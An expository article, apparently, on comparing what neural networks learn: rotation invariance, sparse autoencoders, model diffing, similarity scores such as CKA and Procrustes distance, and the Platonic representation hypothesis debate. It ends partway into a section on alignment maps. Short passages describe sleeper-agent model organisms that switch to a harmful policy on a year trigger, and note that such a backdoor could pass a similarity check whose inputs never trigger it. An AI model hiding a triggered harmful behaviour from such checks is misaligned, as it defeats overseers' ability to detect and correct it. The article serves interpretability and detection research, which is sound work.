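# Comparing what different AI models have learned through a common embedding space

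## Why two models' internal vectors cannot be compared directly

Comparing what different AI models have learned means finding which concepts two neural networks share, and where they differ, by examining the numbers inside them as well as the text they produce. This is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained networks work. Some researchers want to know whether networks with different origins arrive at the same concepts. Developers have the more practical aim of learning how further training changed an existing model. For example, training that made a model more helpful may also have made it flatter its users, and comparing it with the earlier version might show this before users notice.

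The numbers inside a network have meaning only in relation to the rest of that network, and two networks can do exactly the same thing with numbers that look unrelated.

### Layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. A list of *d* numbers is also a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space of *d* dimensions, so researchers speak of vectors and directions. Pythia-70m, a small public model, has six layers, and each activation has 512 numbers.

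Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the activation after a layer as the activation before it plus the outputs of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Since every layer adds to the same total, all the layers of one model must use the same coordinates, but a second model can use different ones.

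### A rotation that changes every number and no output

A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose one layer produces the activation (2, 1), and the next layer computes two outputs from it as weighted sums. The weights (1, 3) give 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5, and the weights (1, −1) give 1. Suppose every point is then rotated by about 53 degrees, so that (x, y) moves to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y). The activation becomes (0.4, 2.2), and the old weights would give 7 and −1.8 instead of 5 and 1. But if the weights are rotated in the same way, the outputs are 5 and 1 again.

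| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| First set of weights | (1, 3) | (−1.8, 2.6) |
| Second set of weights | (1, −1) | (1.4, 0.2) |
| Outputs | 5 and 1 | 5 and 1 |

Rotating the activation h by Q gives hQ. If the next layer's weights change from W to QᵀW, the product is hQQᵀW, which equals hW because QQᵀ is the identity.

A whole transformer can be rotated in the same way if the same rotation is used throughout. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, explains that every matrix that reads from the residual stream or adds to it must turn together, from the first embedding to the final output. Normalisation, which rescales each activation before a layer uses it, is the step most likely to interfere. The common version divides the activation by its length, which a rotation leaves unchanged, and this is the core of the proof that *QuaRot* (2024) sketches.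 (If a model also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, those factors must first be folded into the neighbouring weights.) A numerical check in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) found that the cancellation holds to about fourteen decimal places, while a rotation without the compensating change alters the function. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) contains a theorem that the rotated model gives the same outputs as the original on any input, so a model's outputs cannot reveal which axes it uses.

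Researchers express this by saying that the residual stream has no privileged basis, a result that *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) credits to Elhage and colleagues. The individual axes do matter inside an MLP, as Barez and colleagues explain, because a common operation called ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, setting negative numbers to zero. Even there, one can shuffle the coordinates without consequence.

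Two models could differ by a rotation, and one would expect them to in practice, because training starts from random weights and the training objective depends only on outputs, so it favours no particular orientation. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70m, identical in design but trained from different random starting points. For eight pairs of copies, at seven places in the network, McCann computed the rotation that best mapped one copy's activations onto the other's. On a standard measure of how far a rotation is from no rotation, the average was 31.99, close to the 32.00 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

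The seventeenth number in one model's activation therefore has no particular relation to the seventeenth number in another's. Subtracting one activation from the other doesn't show how the models differ either. In the example above, the two models are functionally identical, but the difference between their activations is (−1.6, 1.2), which is nearly as long as the activation itself. Activations from models of different sizes don't have the same number of entries, so they can't be subtracted directly.

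### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A rotation preserves how directions are arranged relative to one another. This matters because researchers often treat a concept as a direction in activation space, called a feature. The further an activation extends along the direction for "this text is in French", for example, the more strongly that concept is present. Rotating the model changes the feature's coordinates, but the feature still exists and has the same effect. Barez and colleagues call the view that concepts are directions a useful approximation, since researchers have also found concepts with more complicated shapes.

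A space of *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* directions at right angles to each other. Models appear to represent many more concepts than that by using directions that overlap, which is called superposition. For example, a two-dimensional space could hold three features, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If only the third is present, with strength 2, the activation is (1.2, 1.6), and measuring along the first direction gives 1.2 even though the first feature is absent. This interference does little harm as long as few features are present at once. Superposition remains a hypothesis. The main evidence for it is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons responded to several concepts even though there were no more features than neurons.

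If superposition is roughly right, one cannot find features by looking at coordinates one at a time. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has an activation strength *z* and a decoder vector, the direction it contributes. An encoder computes the strengths from the activation *h*, a decoder adds up the decoder vectors in proportion to those strengths to give a reconstruction *ĥ*, and training minimises

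‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …).

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the latents, which cannot be negative, and so pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Decoder vectors are normally fixed at length 1, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the vectors, without making the latents any sparser.

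Suppose the dictionary holds the three directions above, λ is 0.1, and the activation is (1.2, 1.7). The first two latents, at strengths 1.2 and 1.7, reproduce it exactly, so the error is zero and the penalty is 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.29. The third latent alone, at strength 2, gives (1.2, 1.6), with a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.2, for a total of 0.21. Training therefore favours the single latent, even though its reconstruction is slightly wrong. The penalty also tends to make strengths too low when a feature is clearly present, an effect called shrinkage. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* strongest latents.

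Latents have no built-in labels, so researchers often use automated labelling, in which software gathers the passages on which a latent is most active and a language model proposes a short description of what they have in common. To test whether the latent's direction affects the model, researchers use steering: they add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and watch how its behaviour changes. In ablation, they instead remove the activation's component along the direction and see what the model can no longer do. Barez and colleagues treat a successful steering experiment as evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but not as an explanation of how, because the added vector may disturb several features at once.

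These tools are specific to the model they were built on. McCann trained an SAE on one copy of Pythia-70m and applied it to the others, scoring it by explained variance. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time. From the third layer onward the scores were negative, and the worst average was −2.11. Steering vectors also transferred poorly, disturbing the other copies' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the copy they came from. When McCann first rotated the activations into the original copy's coordinates, the SAE's scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

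That is good evidence that most of the mismatch comes from different coordinates, but weaker evidence for McCann's larger claim that the copies are the same model up to a rotation. Even after the rotation, the strengths of individual latents correlated only moderately between copies (0.25 to 0.44, on average). Also, when McCann trained a separate SAE on each copy, the best match for a typical latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Random rotations in 512 dimensions should leave chance matches below 0.2, so it is hard to see how this result and the rotation finding can both hold as stated.

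### Why a fine-tuned model is different

Some pairs of models are related, because developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the model the last one produced. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is called a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers, so that it behaves like an assistant. Preference training and reinforcement learning adjust the model toward outputs that score well, where the scores come from human judgements, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a program runs. Safety training uses the same techniques to make the model refuse dangerous requests and avoid harmful conduct.

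Each training stage starts from a copy of the weights that the previous stage produced. At the start of fine-tuning, the original and fine-tuned models are therefore identical, and the activation difference (the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original's, for the same input, layer and token) is exactly zero. Training then changes the weights in small steps. Rotating the axes would require coordinated changes to every matrix in the network, and training does not reward that. If the original model's activation is (2, 1) and the fine-tuned model's is (2.1, 1.3), the difference of (0.1, 0.3) probably reflects what the model learned in fine-tuning.

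Measurements show that a model's internal coordinates stay largely the same through later training. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared models before and after the later stages in four model families and found cosine similarities above 0.99 between corresponding blocks of weights, although the training had altered every weight matrix. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) found that the patterns of active neurons also changed little in the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 families. The models' behaviour may still have changed substantially, since small changes in the weights can have large effects.

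A model's internal directions stay roughly fixed only for a limited stretch of training. McCann also compared an early checkpoint of Pythia-70m, step 3,000, with the final one at step 143,000. An SAE trained on the early checkpoint scored 0.91 on that checkpoint and −0.86 on the final model, and a fitted rotation raised the second score to 0.73. This is one pair of checkpoints at one layer, and it spans nearly all of pretraining, far more training than most fine-tuning involves. Still, subtracting one checkpoint's vectors from another's is safest when there was little training between them.

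The simplest cases are artificial. Researchers use narrow fine-tuning, in which all the additional data share one subject or behaviour, to make model organisms. These are models with a known unusual behaviour, which researchers use to test whether a method can find it. Behaviour that nobody trained in deliberately may be harder to find. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tested their method on ten model organisms, including models trained to believe false facts and models that play a guessing game around a forbidden word. Another well-known model organism is the sleeper agent, which behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and switches to a harmful policy when it gives 2024. Barez and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues could tell the two states apart almost perfectly with a single direction in activation space. MacDiarmid attributed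 this to the two sets of activations being so far apart that many directions would have worked.

### The idea of model diffing

Model diffing is the study of how two models differ, usually a model and its fine-tuned version. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to OpenAI's interpretability team, Clarity, in 2018. An early public account is *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a post about the thinking of that team's leader. The aim described there was to find systematically how models differ at the level of concepts, so that an overseer could follow how a model changes during training.

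The name comes from software. Programmers reviewing a new version of a program read the "diff", the list of lines that changed, rather than the whole program. Lindsey and colleagues hoped that safety reviewers could likewise concentrate on what had changed since a previously deployed model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, give the main reason to expect this to be easier than explaining a whole model. Fine-tuning typically uses far less computation than pretraining, so its effects should be limited in scope, yet it produces much of the behaviour that people care about, including faults such as flattery.

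The argument is plausible, but it is an expectation about models in general, not a finding about any particular model. Minder and colleagues note that there is no conclusive evidence for the common belief that fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities the model already had. The argument also weakens as developers devote more of their computation to the later stages. The analogy with software is imperfect too, because a programmer's diff consists of a few readable lines, whereas fine-tuning slightly changes practically every weight, and none of the changes is directly readable.

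Comparing a parent model with its child therefore requires some common ground if the result is to be intelligible, and unrelated models cannot be compared at all without it. Researchers have used four kinds of common ground. The first is a similarity score, which reduces the comparison to one number that is unaffected by changes such as rotation. The second is a map that translates one model's activations into the other's coordinates. The third is an embedding from an outside model, which computes a vector for a piece of text or other data. These embeddings can place both models' contents in one space that belongs to neither. The fourth is a shared dictionary of features, such as a crosscoder, which is an SAE with one set of latents and a separate decoder for each model.

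## When two representations count as similar

A similarity score compares two models through their activations on the same inputs. Suppose a researcher runs *n* sentences through both models and records one activation per sentence at a chosen layer. Each model yields a matrix with one row per sentence and one column for each number in the activation. Researchers call this matrix the model's representation of the sentences. A score reduces the two matrices, X and Y, to a single number. Since a rotation can change every entry of X without affecting the model's outputs, a useful score has to ignore some differences between the matrices, and much of the disagreement in this field is about which ones.

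### Choosing what to ignore

An invariance is a kind of change that does not affect the score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a score *m* as invariant to a group of changes if m(X, Y) = m(φ(X), φ′(Y)) for any φ and φ′ in the group. Two representations are equivalent under that group if one of its changes turns the first into the second. A score invariant to the group cannot distinguish equivalent representations, so "similar" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the invariances.

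Their survey describes six common groups of transformations. Permutations reorder the columns. Orthogonal transformations include permutations, rotations and reflections, all of which preserve the distances and angles between activations. Isotropic scaling multiplies every number by the same positive constant, and translation adds the same vector to every activation. Invertible linear transformations are broader because they can also stretch some directions more than others, as long as the change is reversible. Affine transformations combine an invertible linear transformation with a translation.

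Raghu and colleagues, who proposed an early similarity score for neural networks, argued in 2017 that a score should ignore every invertible linear transformation, since the next layer's weights could undo it. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, objected that such a score fails when each activation has many numbers and there are few inputs. Suppose two models each represent three sentences with three numbers per sentence, giving 3 × 3 matrices X and Y. If X is invertible, multiplying it by X⁻¹Y gives Y, whatever Y is. The same happens whenever activations have at least as many numbers as there are inputs and the matrices have full rank, so on 1,000 sentences, two models with 4,096 numbers per activation would get a perfect score no matter what they had learned.

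More inputs would solve that problem, but Kornblith and colleagues had a deeper objection. A representation's principal components are its directions of greatest variance, in descending order, each at right angles to the others. Networks with different random starting points develop similar large components, and training tends to learn along high-variance directions first. The variance along a direction is therefore informative, and a score invariant to stretching ignores it. They recommended using a score that ignores only orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling. This is a sensible default, but someone who only wants to know whether a model encodes a fact at all, however faintly, has reason to ignore stretching too.

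### How the main scores work

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which came from neuroscience, compares the distances between inputs rather than their coordinates. The researcher computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each model, then correlates the two lists. Suppose the distances from "dog" to "cat", "dog" to "car" and "cat" to "car" are 1, 5 and 6 in one model and 20, 90 and 95 in the other. The distances have the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) uses this rank version with cosine distances. A thousand inputs make 499,500 pairs, mostly of unrelated inputs, so RSA mainly reflects the overall layout.

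Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in X and a direction in Y along which the inputs' positions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the representation with fewer dimensions has no directions left. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares. Because each direction counts equally, noise in directions with little variance can dominate the score. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), proposed by Raghu and colleagues, first keeps only the largest principal components, enough to explain a fixed share of the variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the components but gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the representation.

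Procrustes distance is what remains after the best possible rotation. It is the minimum of ‖Y − XQ‖² over all orthogonal matrices Q, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and it has the closed form

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗.

The last term is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, which measure how strongly the two representations vary together along each matched pair of directions. Researchers usually first subtract each column's average and scale each matrix to size 1, so the distance runs from 0 to 2. McCann's fitted rotations between copies of Pythia-70m are solutions to the same problem.

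Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), the score that Kornblith and colleagues introduced for neural networks, starts from the same centred matrices:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

CKA's numerator sums the squared dot products of every column of X with every column of Y. You can get the same quantity by taking the dot product of every pair of inputs' representations within each model, then comparing the two resulting tables by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, so CKA is closely related to RSA. A score of 1 means the representations are the same up to rotation and uniform scaling.

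Mutual nearest neighbours uses only the closest inputs. For each input, the researcher finds its *k* nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many appear in both lists. The score is the average overlap divided by *k*, and the distances to the neighbours don't affect it. With *k* = 10, a score of 0.135 means that the two lists share an average of 1.35 neighbours out of ten.

| Score | Ignores | Depends mostly on |
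|---|---|---|
| RSA, rank version | Rotation, uniform scaling, and changes that keep distances in order | The order of all pairwise distances |
| CCA | Any invertible linear transformation | Shared directions, large or small |
| SVCCA | The same, if the retained directions stay the same | Shared directions among the larger components |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation, and scaling after normalisation | Shared directions, in proportion to variance |
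| Linear CKA | Rotation and uniform scaling | The few largest components |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Rotation, uniform scaling and exact distances | Which inputs lie closest together |

### What a high score can miss

CKA became popular because of a 2019 test. If two networks have the same design and differ only in their random starting points, each layer of one should resemble the corresponding layer of the other more than it resembles any other layer. Kornblith and colleagues reported that CKA matched the layers correctly, even between networks of different widths, where earlier scores failed. This was good evidence that CKA ignores unimportant differences, but it gave no evidence that CKA detects important ones.

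Linear CKA can be close to 1 even when one representation lacks half of the other's features. Suppose X has two uncorrelated features, with variances 100 and 1, and Y keeps only the first. Per input, ‖XᵀY‖² is 100² = 10,000, ‖XᵀX‖ is √(100² + 1²) ≈ 100.005, and ‖YᵀY‖ is 100, so CKA is 10,000 / 10,000.5, or about 0.99995. If Y instead replaces the second feature with unrelated noise of the same variance, CKA is still about 0.9999. This happens because CKA squares the variances, which gives the larger feature 10,000 times the weight of the smaller one. Procrustes distance weights them 100 to 1, and CCA weights them equally.

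| | Second feature removed | Second feature replaced by noise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (1 = same) | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |
| Procrustes distance (0 = same, 2 = maximum) | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Average canonical correlation (1 = same) | 1 | 0.5 |

CCA does not detect the removal, because it computes only as many matches as the narrower representation has directions. Mutual nearest neighbours does detect it. With 1,000 normally distributed inputs and k = 10, the overlap falls below one half, because inputs that are close on the large feature are often far apart on the small one.

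The same weakness appears in real networks. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from BERT, an early language model, starting with the smallest. To measure how much usable information was left, they trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the remaining activations to tell positive from negative film reviews. They set each measure's threshold for a noticeable change at the typical distance between two BERT models with different random starting points. At the last layer, CKA crossed its threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance crossed its threshold with about 85% deleted and accuracy at about 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% deleted and accuracy at about 75%. The researchers concluded that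 CKA fails to detect changes outside the top 10 components.

PWCCA had the opposite fault of reacting too strongly to a network's random starting point. Under PWCCA, the seventh layers of two BERT models with different starting points were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in the same model. This makes PWCCA of little use for comparing separately trained networks.

For a base model and its fine-tuned version, CKA's fault is the more serious one. Fine-tuning may add an important feature, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, that accounts for little of the variance across ordinary text. If that feature has variance 1 and an existing feature has variance 100, the calculation above applies unchanged, and CKA is 0.99995. A CKA near 1 is therefore poor evidence that training left behaviour unchanged. Similarity scores can detect heavier retraining. *The Platonic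 Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) found that the image side of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, became less aligned with language models after fine-tuning on image classification. But such a score doesn't show what changed, and if it ignores rotation, it also discards the shared coordinates that make closely related models easy to compare. No score can detect a change that the chosen inputs never trigger, so a sleeper agent tested only on prompts from 2023 may look just like an ordinary model.

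Researchers can measure how well a similarity score tracks behaviour. Ding and colleagues built a benchmark from 30,480 examples, varying the starting point, the layer and the number of deleted components. In each collection of representations, they took the most accurate one as a reference and checked whether the representations that a score placed further from it also differed more from it in accuracy. Procrustes distance, a classical measure that researchers had often overlooked, did consistently well, while CCA and CKA did poorly on the tests of layer depth and deleted components. But when the benchmark tested performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, none of the scores beat chance on one set of models.

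Neuroscientists infer things about the brain from artificial networks whose activity resembles it. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested whether similarity scores can identify a network's architecture, using vision networks of known architecture in place of the brain. The team compared each network with six candidates, one of which had the right architecture. CKA always ranked the right candidate first, but some wrong ones scored nearly as high. This was true even in a case where the right candidate had exactly the same weights as the target, and its score fell short of 1 only because the team had sampled 3,000 of the target's units. The results also depended on which images the team used. Two networks can therefore have a high similarity score even if they work quite differently inside.

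### Similarity that arises by chance

Two unrelated representations should score zero, but with CKA they usually don't. Suppose X and Y are independent, and each has *d* uncorrelated columns of variance 1. With 10,000 inputs, the squared correlation between any two unrelated columns averages only 1/10,000. But if d = 4,096 there are almost 16.8 million pairs of columns, and the squares add up to about 1,678. Each representation compared with itself gives 4,096 plus the same 1,678, or 5,774. CKA is therefore about 1,678 / 5,774 = 0.29 for data with nothing in common. In general the value is about

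(d/n) / (1 + d/n),

so with only 1,024 inputs it would be 0.8. Real activations have most of their variance in far fewer directions, which lowers the figure, but by an amount that differs from model to model. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call this the width confounder: a wider model can look more similar to everything merely because it is wider. It may account for part of what Kornblith and colleagues found in 2019, that wider networks learn more similar representations.

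Mutual nearest neighbours is much less affected by the width of the representations. If two representations of n inputs are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k nearest neighbours in the other. The expected score is therefore k/(n − 1) at any width, or just under 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024.

Depth inflates scores too, because nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers often score every pair of layers and report the highest result. If one model has 32 layers and the other has 24, that is the highest of 768 scores. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 1,000 is about 3.2 above. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but deeper models still have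 more chances to get a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what chance produces with the very same models and inputs:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers on the correctly matched inputs, and keep the maximum. This is the observed score.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second model's matrices, so that the first model's activation for one input is now paired with the second model's activation for some other input. Use the same shuffle at every layer.
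3. Recompute every pair of layers and keep the maximum again. Any similarity that remains is due to chance.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 200, and sort the 200 shuffled maxima together with the observed one. For a 5% error rate, the threshold τ is the 191st of the 201 values, counting from the lowest.
5. Report (observed − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if that is negative.

If the observed maximum is 0.45 and τ is 0.30, the corrected score is 0.15 / 0.70, or about 0.21. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1. The shuffles also give a p-value, the fraction of the 201 values that are at least as large as the observed maximum. Taking the maximum within each shuffle is essential. When Gröger and colleagues instead corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, the score still rose with depth. On synthetic data with no relationship, the full procedure kept corrected scores at zero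 and raised false alarms no more than 5% of the time.

The procedure assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, which fails if, for example, many of the sentences come from one document. It also tests only whether the two models' activations are related at all, which is a low bar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a comparison of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, found that randomly initialised models scored higher on similarity than trained ones. A shuffled baseline would not correct for this similarity, because two untrained networks still receive the same sentences, and sentences that share words tend to get similar activations in both. Measuring what training contributed also requires untrained models as a baseline.

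### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A large claim depends on these technical points. Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. Here the prisoners are AI models, and the shadows are images, text and other data.

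The argument begins with the premise that different kinds of data are projections of the same events: an apple in the world gives rise both to photographs of apples and to sentences about them. The next premise is that learning from data recovers how those events are related. For an idealised family of learners, Huh and colleagues show that the similarity between two representations comes to equal the pointwise mutual information of the underlying events, plus a constant:

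PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two events occur together than they would if they were independent. If red and orange each appear in 10% of scenes, and together in 4%, their PMI is log(0.04 / 0.01) = log 4, or about 1.4. Since this is a fact about the scenes, a model of images and a model of text should arrive at the same value.

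One reason actual networks would approach this ideal, according to Huh and colleagues, is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so models that have to do more have less room to differ. Another is that a larger network can express more functions, so two large networks are more likely to both include the best solution. If they are right, alignment should rise as models become larger and more capable. The prediction is about the similarities between inputs, not their coordinates, so two models that differ only by a rotation would count as fully converged.

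The premise about projections is the most doubtful. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the derivation treats each sensor as a one-to-one view of the underlying events, but the word "apple" doesn't specify whether the fruit is red or green, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. *Reality and Practice*, a 2026 conference paper, accepts the measurements but argues on philosophical grounds that the Platonic framing doesn't follow from them, because the endpoint identified in the mathematics is a statistic about which things occur together. That seems right, although it would still be remarkable for unrelated models to find the same statistic.

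*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) offers a firmer version for models that learn by predicting one view's embedding from another's. It proves that separately trained models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their two kinds of data depict the same world and the paired views in training relate the same states of that world. Ordinary language models learn by predicting the next token, which is an inefficient way to reach alignment. A text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained as the theorem describes, aligned better than language models 660 times its size.

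The original evidence had two main parts. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks were more alike than those that did badly. They then took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and scored each pair of models by mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models. Language models that agreed more with the vision models also tended to do better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

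A correlation of that kind doesn't establish that alignment is a sign of a better model. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate noisy samples of the same problem. For a simple linear network they could calculate the correlation between two copies' representations. When there are more training examples than input dimensions, it is

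SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)),

where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise and α is the number of examples per dimension. With equal amounts of signal and noise, the correlation is 0.5 at α = 2 but only 0.09 at α = 1.1. Below α = 1 a different formula applies, and at α = 0.5 it gives 0.17. More data can thus make models less alike before it makes them more alike. The larger, nonlinear networks in the study behaved similarly, and better performance on new data did not always come with closer alignment. These were small controlled problems, but they show that alignment and competence can come apart.

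### How the hypothesis has fared

Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original 1,024 captioned pictures, and measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language models' ability. After correction, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry had been an effect of width and depth, although some correlation remained. The agreement about neighbours was real, but the team found no alignment in the models' distances to nearby inputs.

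The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student, is that networks converge on which inputs are near which others, but not necessarily on a common geometry. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since models with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse isn't true.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison between local and global scores was flawed because the scores differ in more than scale. Mutual nearest neighbours measures only which inputs are close together, while CKA also depends on how close they are. The team therefore devised a global score that ignores the size of the distances. For each model, they link the closest pair of inputs, then the next closest, skipping any link between inputs that are already connected, until every input belongs to one tree.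 The score is the fraction of links that the two models' trees share. After correction, this score also rose with the models' capacity. When the team also required the models to agree on the lengths of the shared links, alignment weakened and the trend flattened for both neighbours and trees.

The distinction between which inputs are related and how far apart they are looks sound. The evidence for global convergence is less clear, because the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these local links make up at least half of the total.

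Koepke and colleagues argued that even the neighbours agree only roughly. A collection of 1,024 pictures may contain so few cars that the ten nearest neighbours of a car picture include no other car. Two models can then pick the same neighbours because there are no closer matches to choose from. So the team kept the original pictures as queries and enlarged the collection in which each model searched for neighbours. With 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Chance overlap also falls as the collection grows, but that explains less than 0.01 of the drop. Overlap between models of the same kind, such as two language models, stayed much higher, at between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections.

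When *k* was kept at 1% of the collection's size, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, and Koepke and colleagues conclude that the "local" agreement which survived Gröger's correction is agreement about broad categories. This seems a fair reading of what the original test measured, but it doesn't explain why CKA, which also reflects coarse structure, lost most of its trend under the same correction. You's distinction between relations and distances may explain that.

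A further experiment used labelled pictures from ImageNet with long machine-written captions. Agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of that between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA. Agreement peaked when the team kept just the three largest components of each representation, which carried 80% of the weight in CKA. As in the earlier hard example, but on a larger scale, a few big components produce a high CKA while the finer structure differs. The team concluded that most of the disagreement lies within categories, but their figures leave some doubt about that, because RSA within single categories reached 77–85% of the vision models' level, about the same as the roughly 84% (0.79 against 0.94) for the arrangement of whole categories.

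The predicted trend has also become less certain. Using the original pictures and 55 language models, Koepke and colleagues found that recent models no longer followed the earlier relationship between ability and alignment. When ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than guessing the newer models' average alignment would have. The trend partly continued on the measures of text prediction and common sense used in 2024.

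Poor captions may be part of the reason. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models on several collections of captioned pictures. With the short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation between alignment and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.46. It was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, and still 0.59 after a language model had cut those captions to a tenth of their length. Clean, informative captions therefore seem to matter more than long ones. Alignment also correlated with scores on science questions (0.73), but not significantly with scores on mathematics problems, which makes sense if the models share knowledge of visible things. The trend therefore holds for newer models, but only at the coarse level, since Herbst's team also used ten neighbours out of 1,024.

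Huh and colleagues appear not to have published a reply to these critiques, though Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, the senior member of the MIT group, for discussing their disagreements. A few months earlier, Isola had argued in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that science looks for what is universal, so the cases where models converge are more telling than the cases where they don't. Alexei Efros, who worked on the critique with Koepke and had advised three of the four MIT researchers, objected in the same article that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain much the same information by design, unlike most of what we encounter in the world. Isola's argument supports the claim that models share some structure, which nobody in this debate now denies. It gives less support to the claim that they are heading toward one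 complete representation, because that depends on the cases where they still differ.

The dispute is mostly about models trained on different kinds of data, since models trained on the same kind agree far more. Herbst and colleagues found neighbour overlaps of around 0.5 between two language models, compared with at most 0.14 between a language model and a vision model on the same Wikipedia data. In Koepke's ImageNet experiment, six language models from different families ordered the captions within each category almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98.

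## Translating one model's space into another's

An alignment map is a function that takes an activation from one model and predicts a second model's activation for the same input. Because the map translates individual vectors, rather than giving one number for a whole set of inputs as a similarity score does, researchers can test it by using its output in the second model. For example, they can translate the first model's direction for "this text is in French" and see whether adding the result to the second model's activations makes that model write French.

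### Fitting a map to paired inputs

The simplest maps need paired data, meaning the same inputs run through both models. If X and Y are the two models' representations, a least-squares map is the matrix W and offset b that minimise ‖XW + b − Y‖². A rotation-only map minimises the same error with W restricted to orthogonal matrices, which is the Procrustes problem again.

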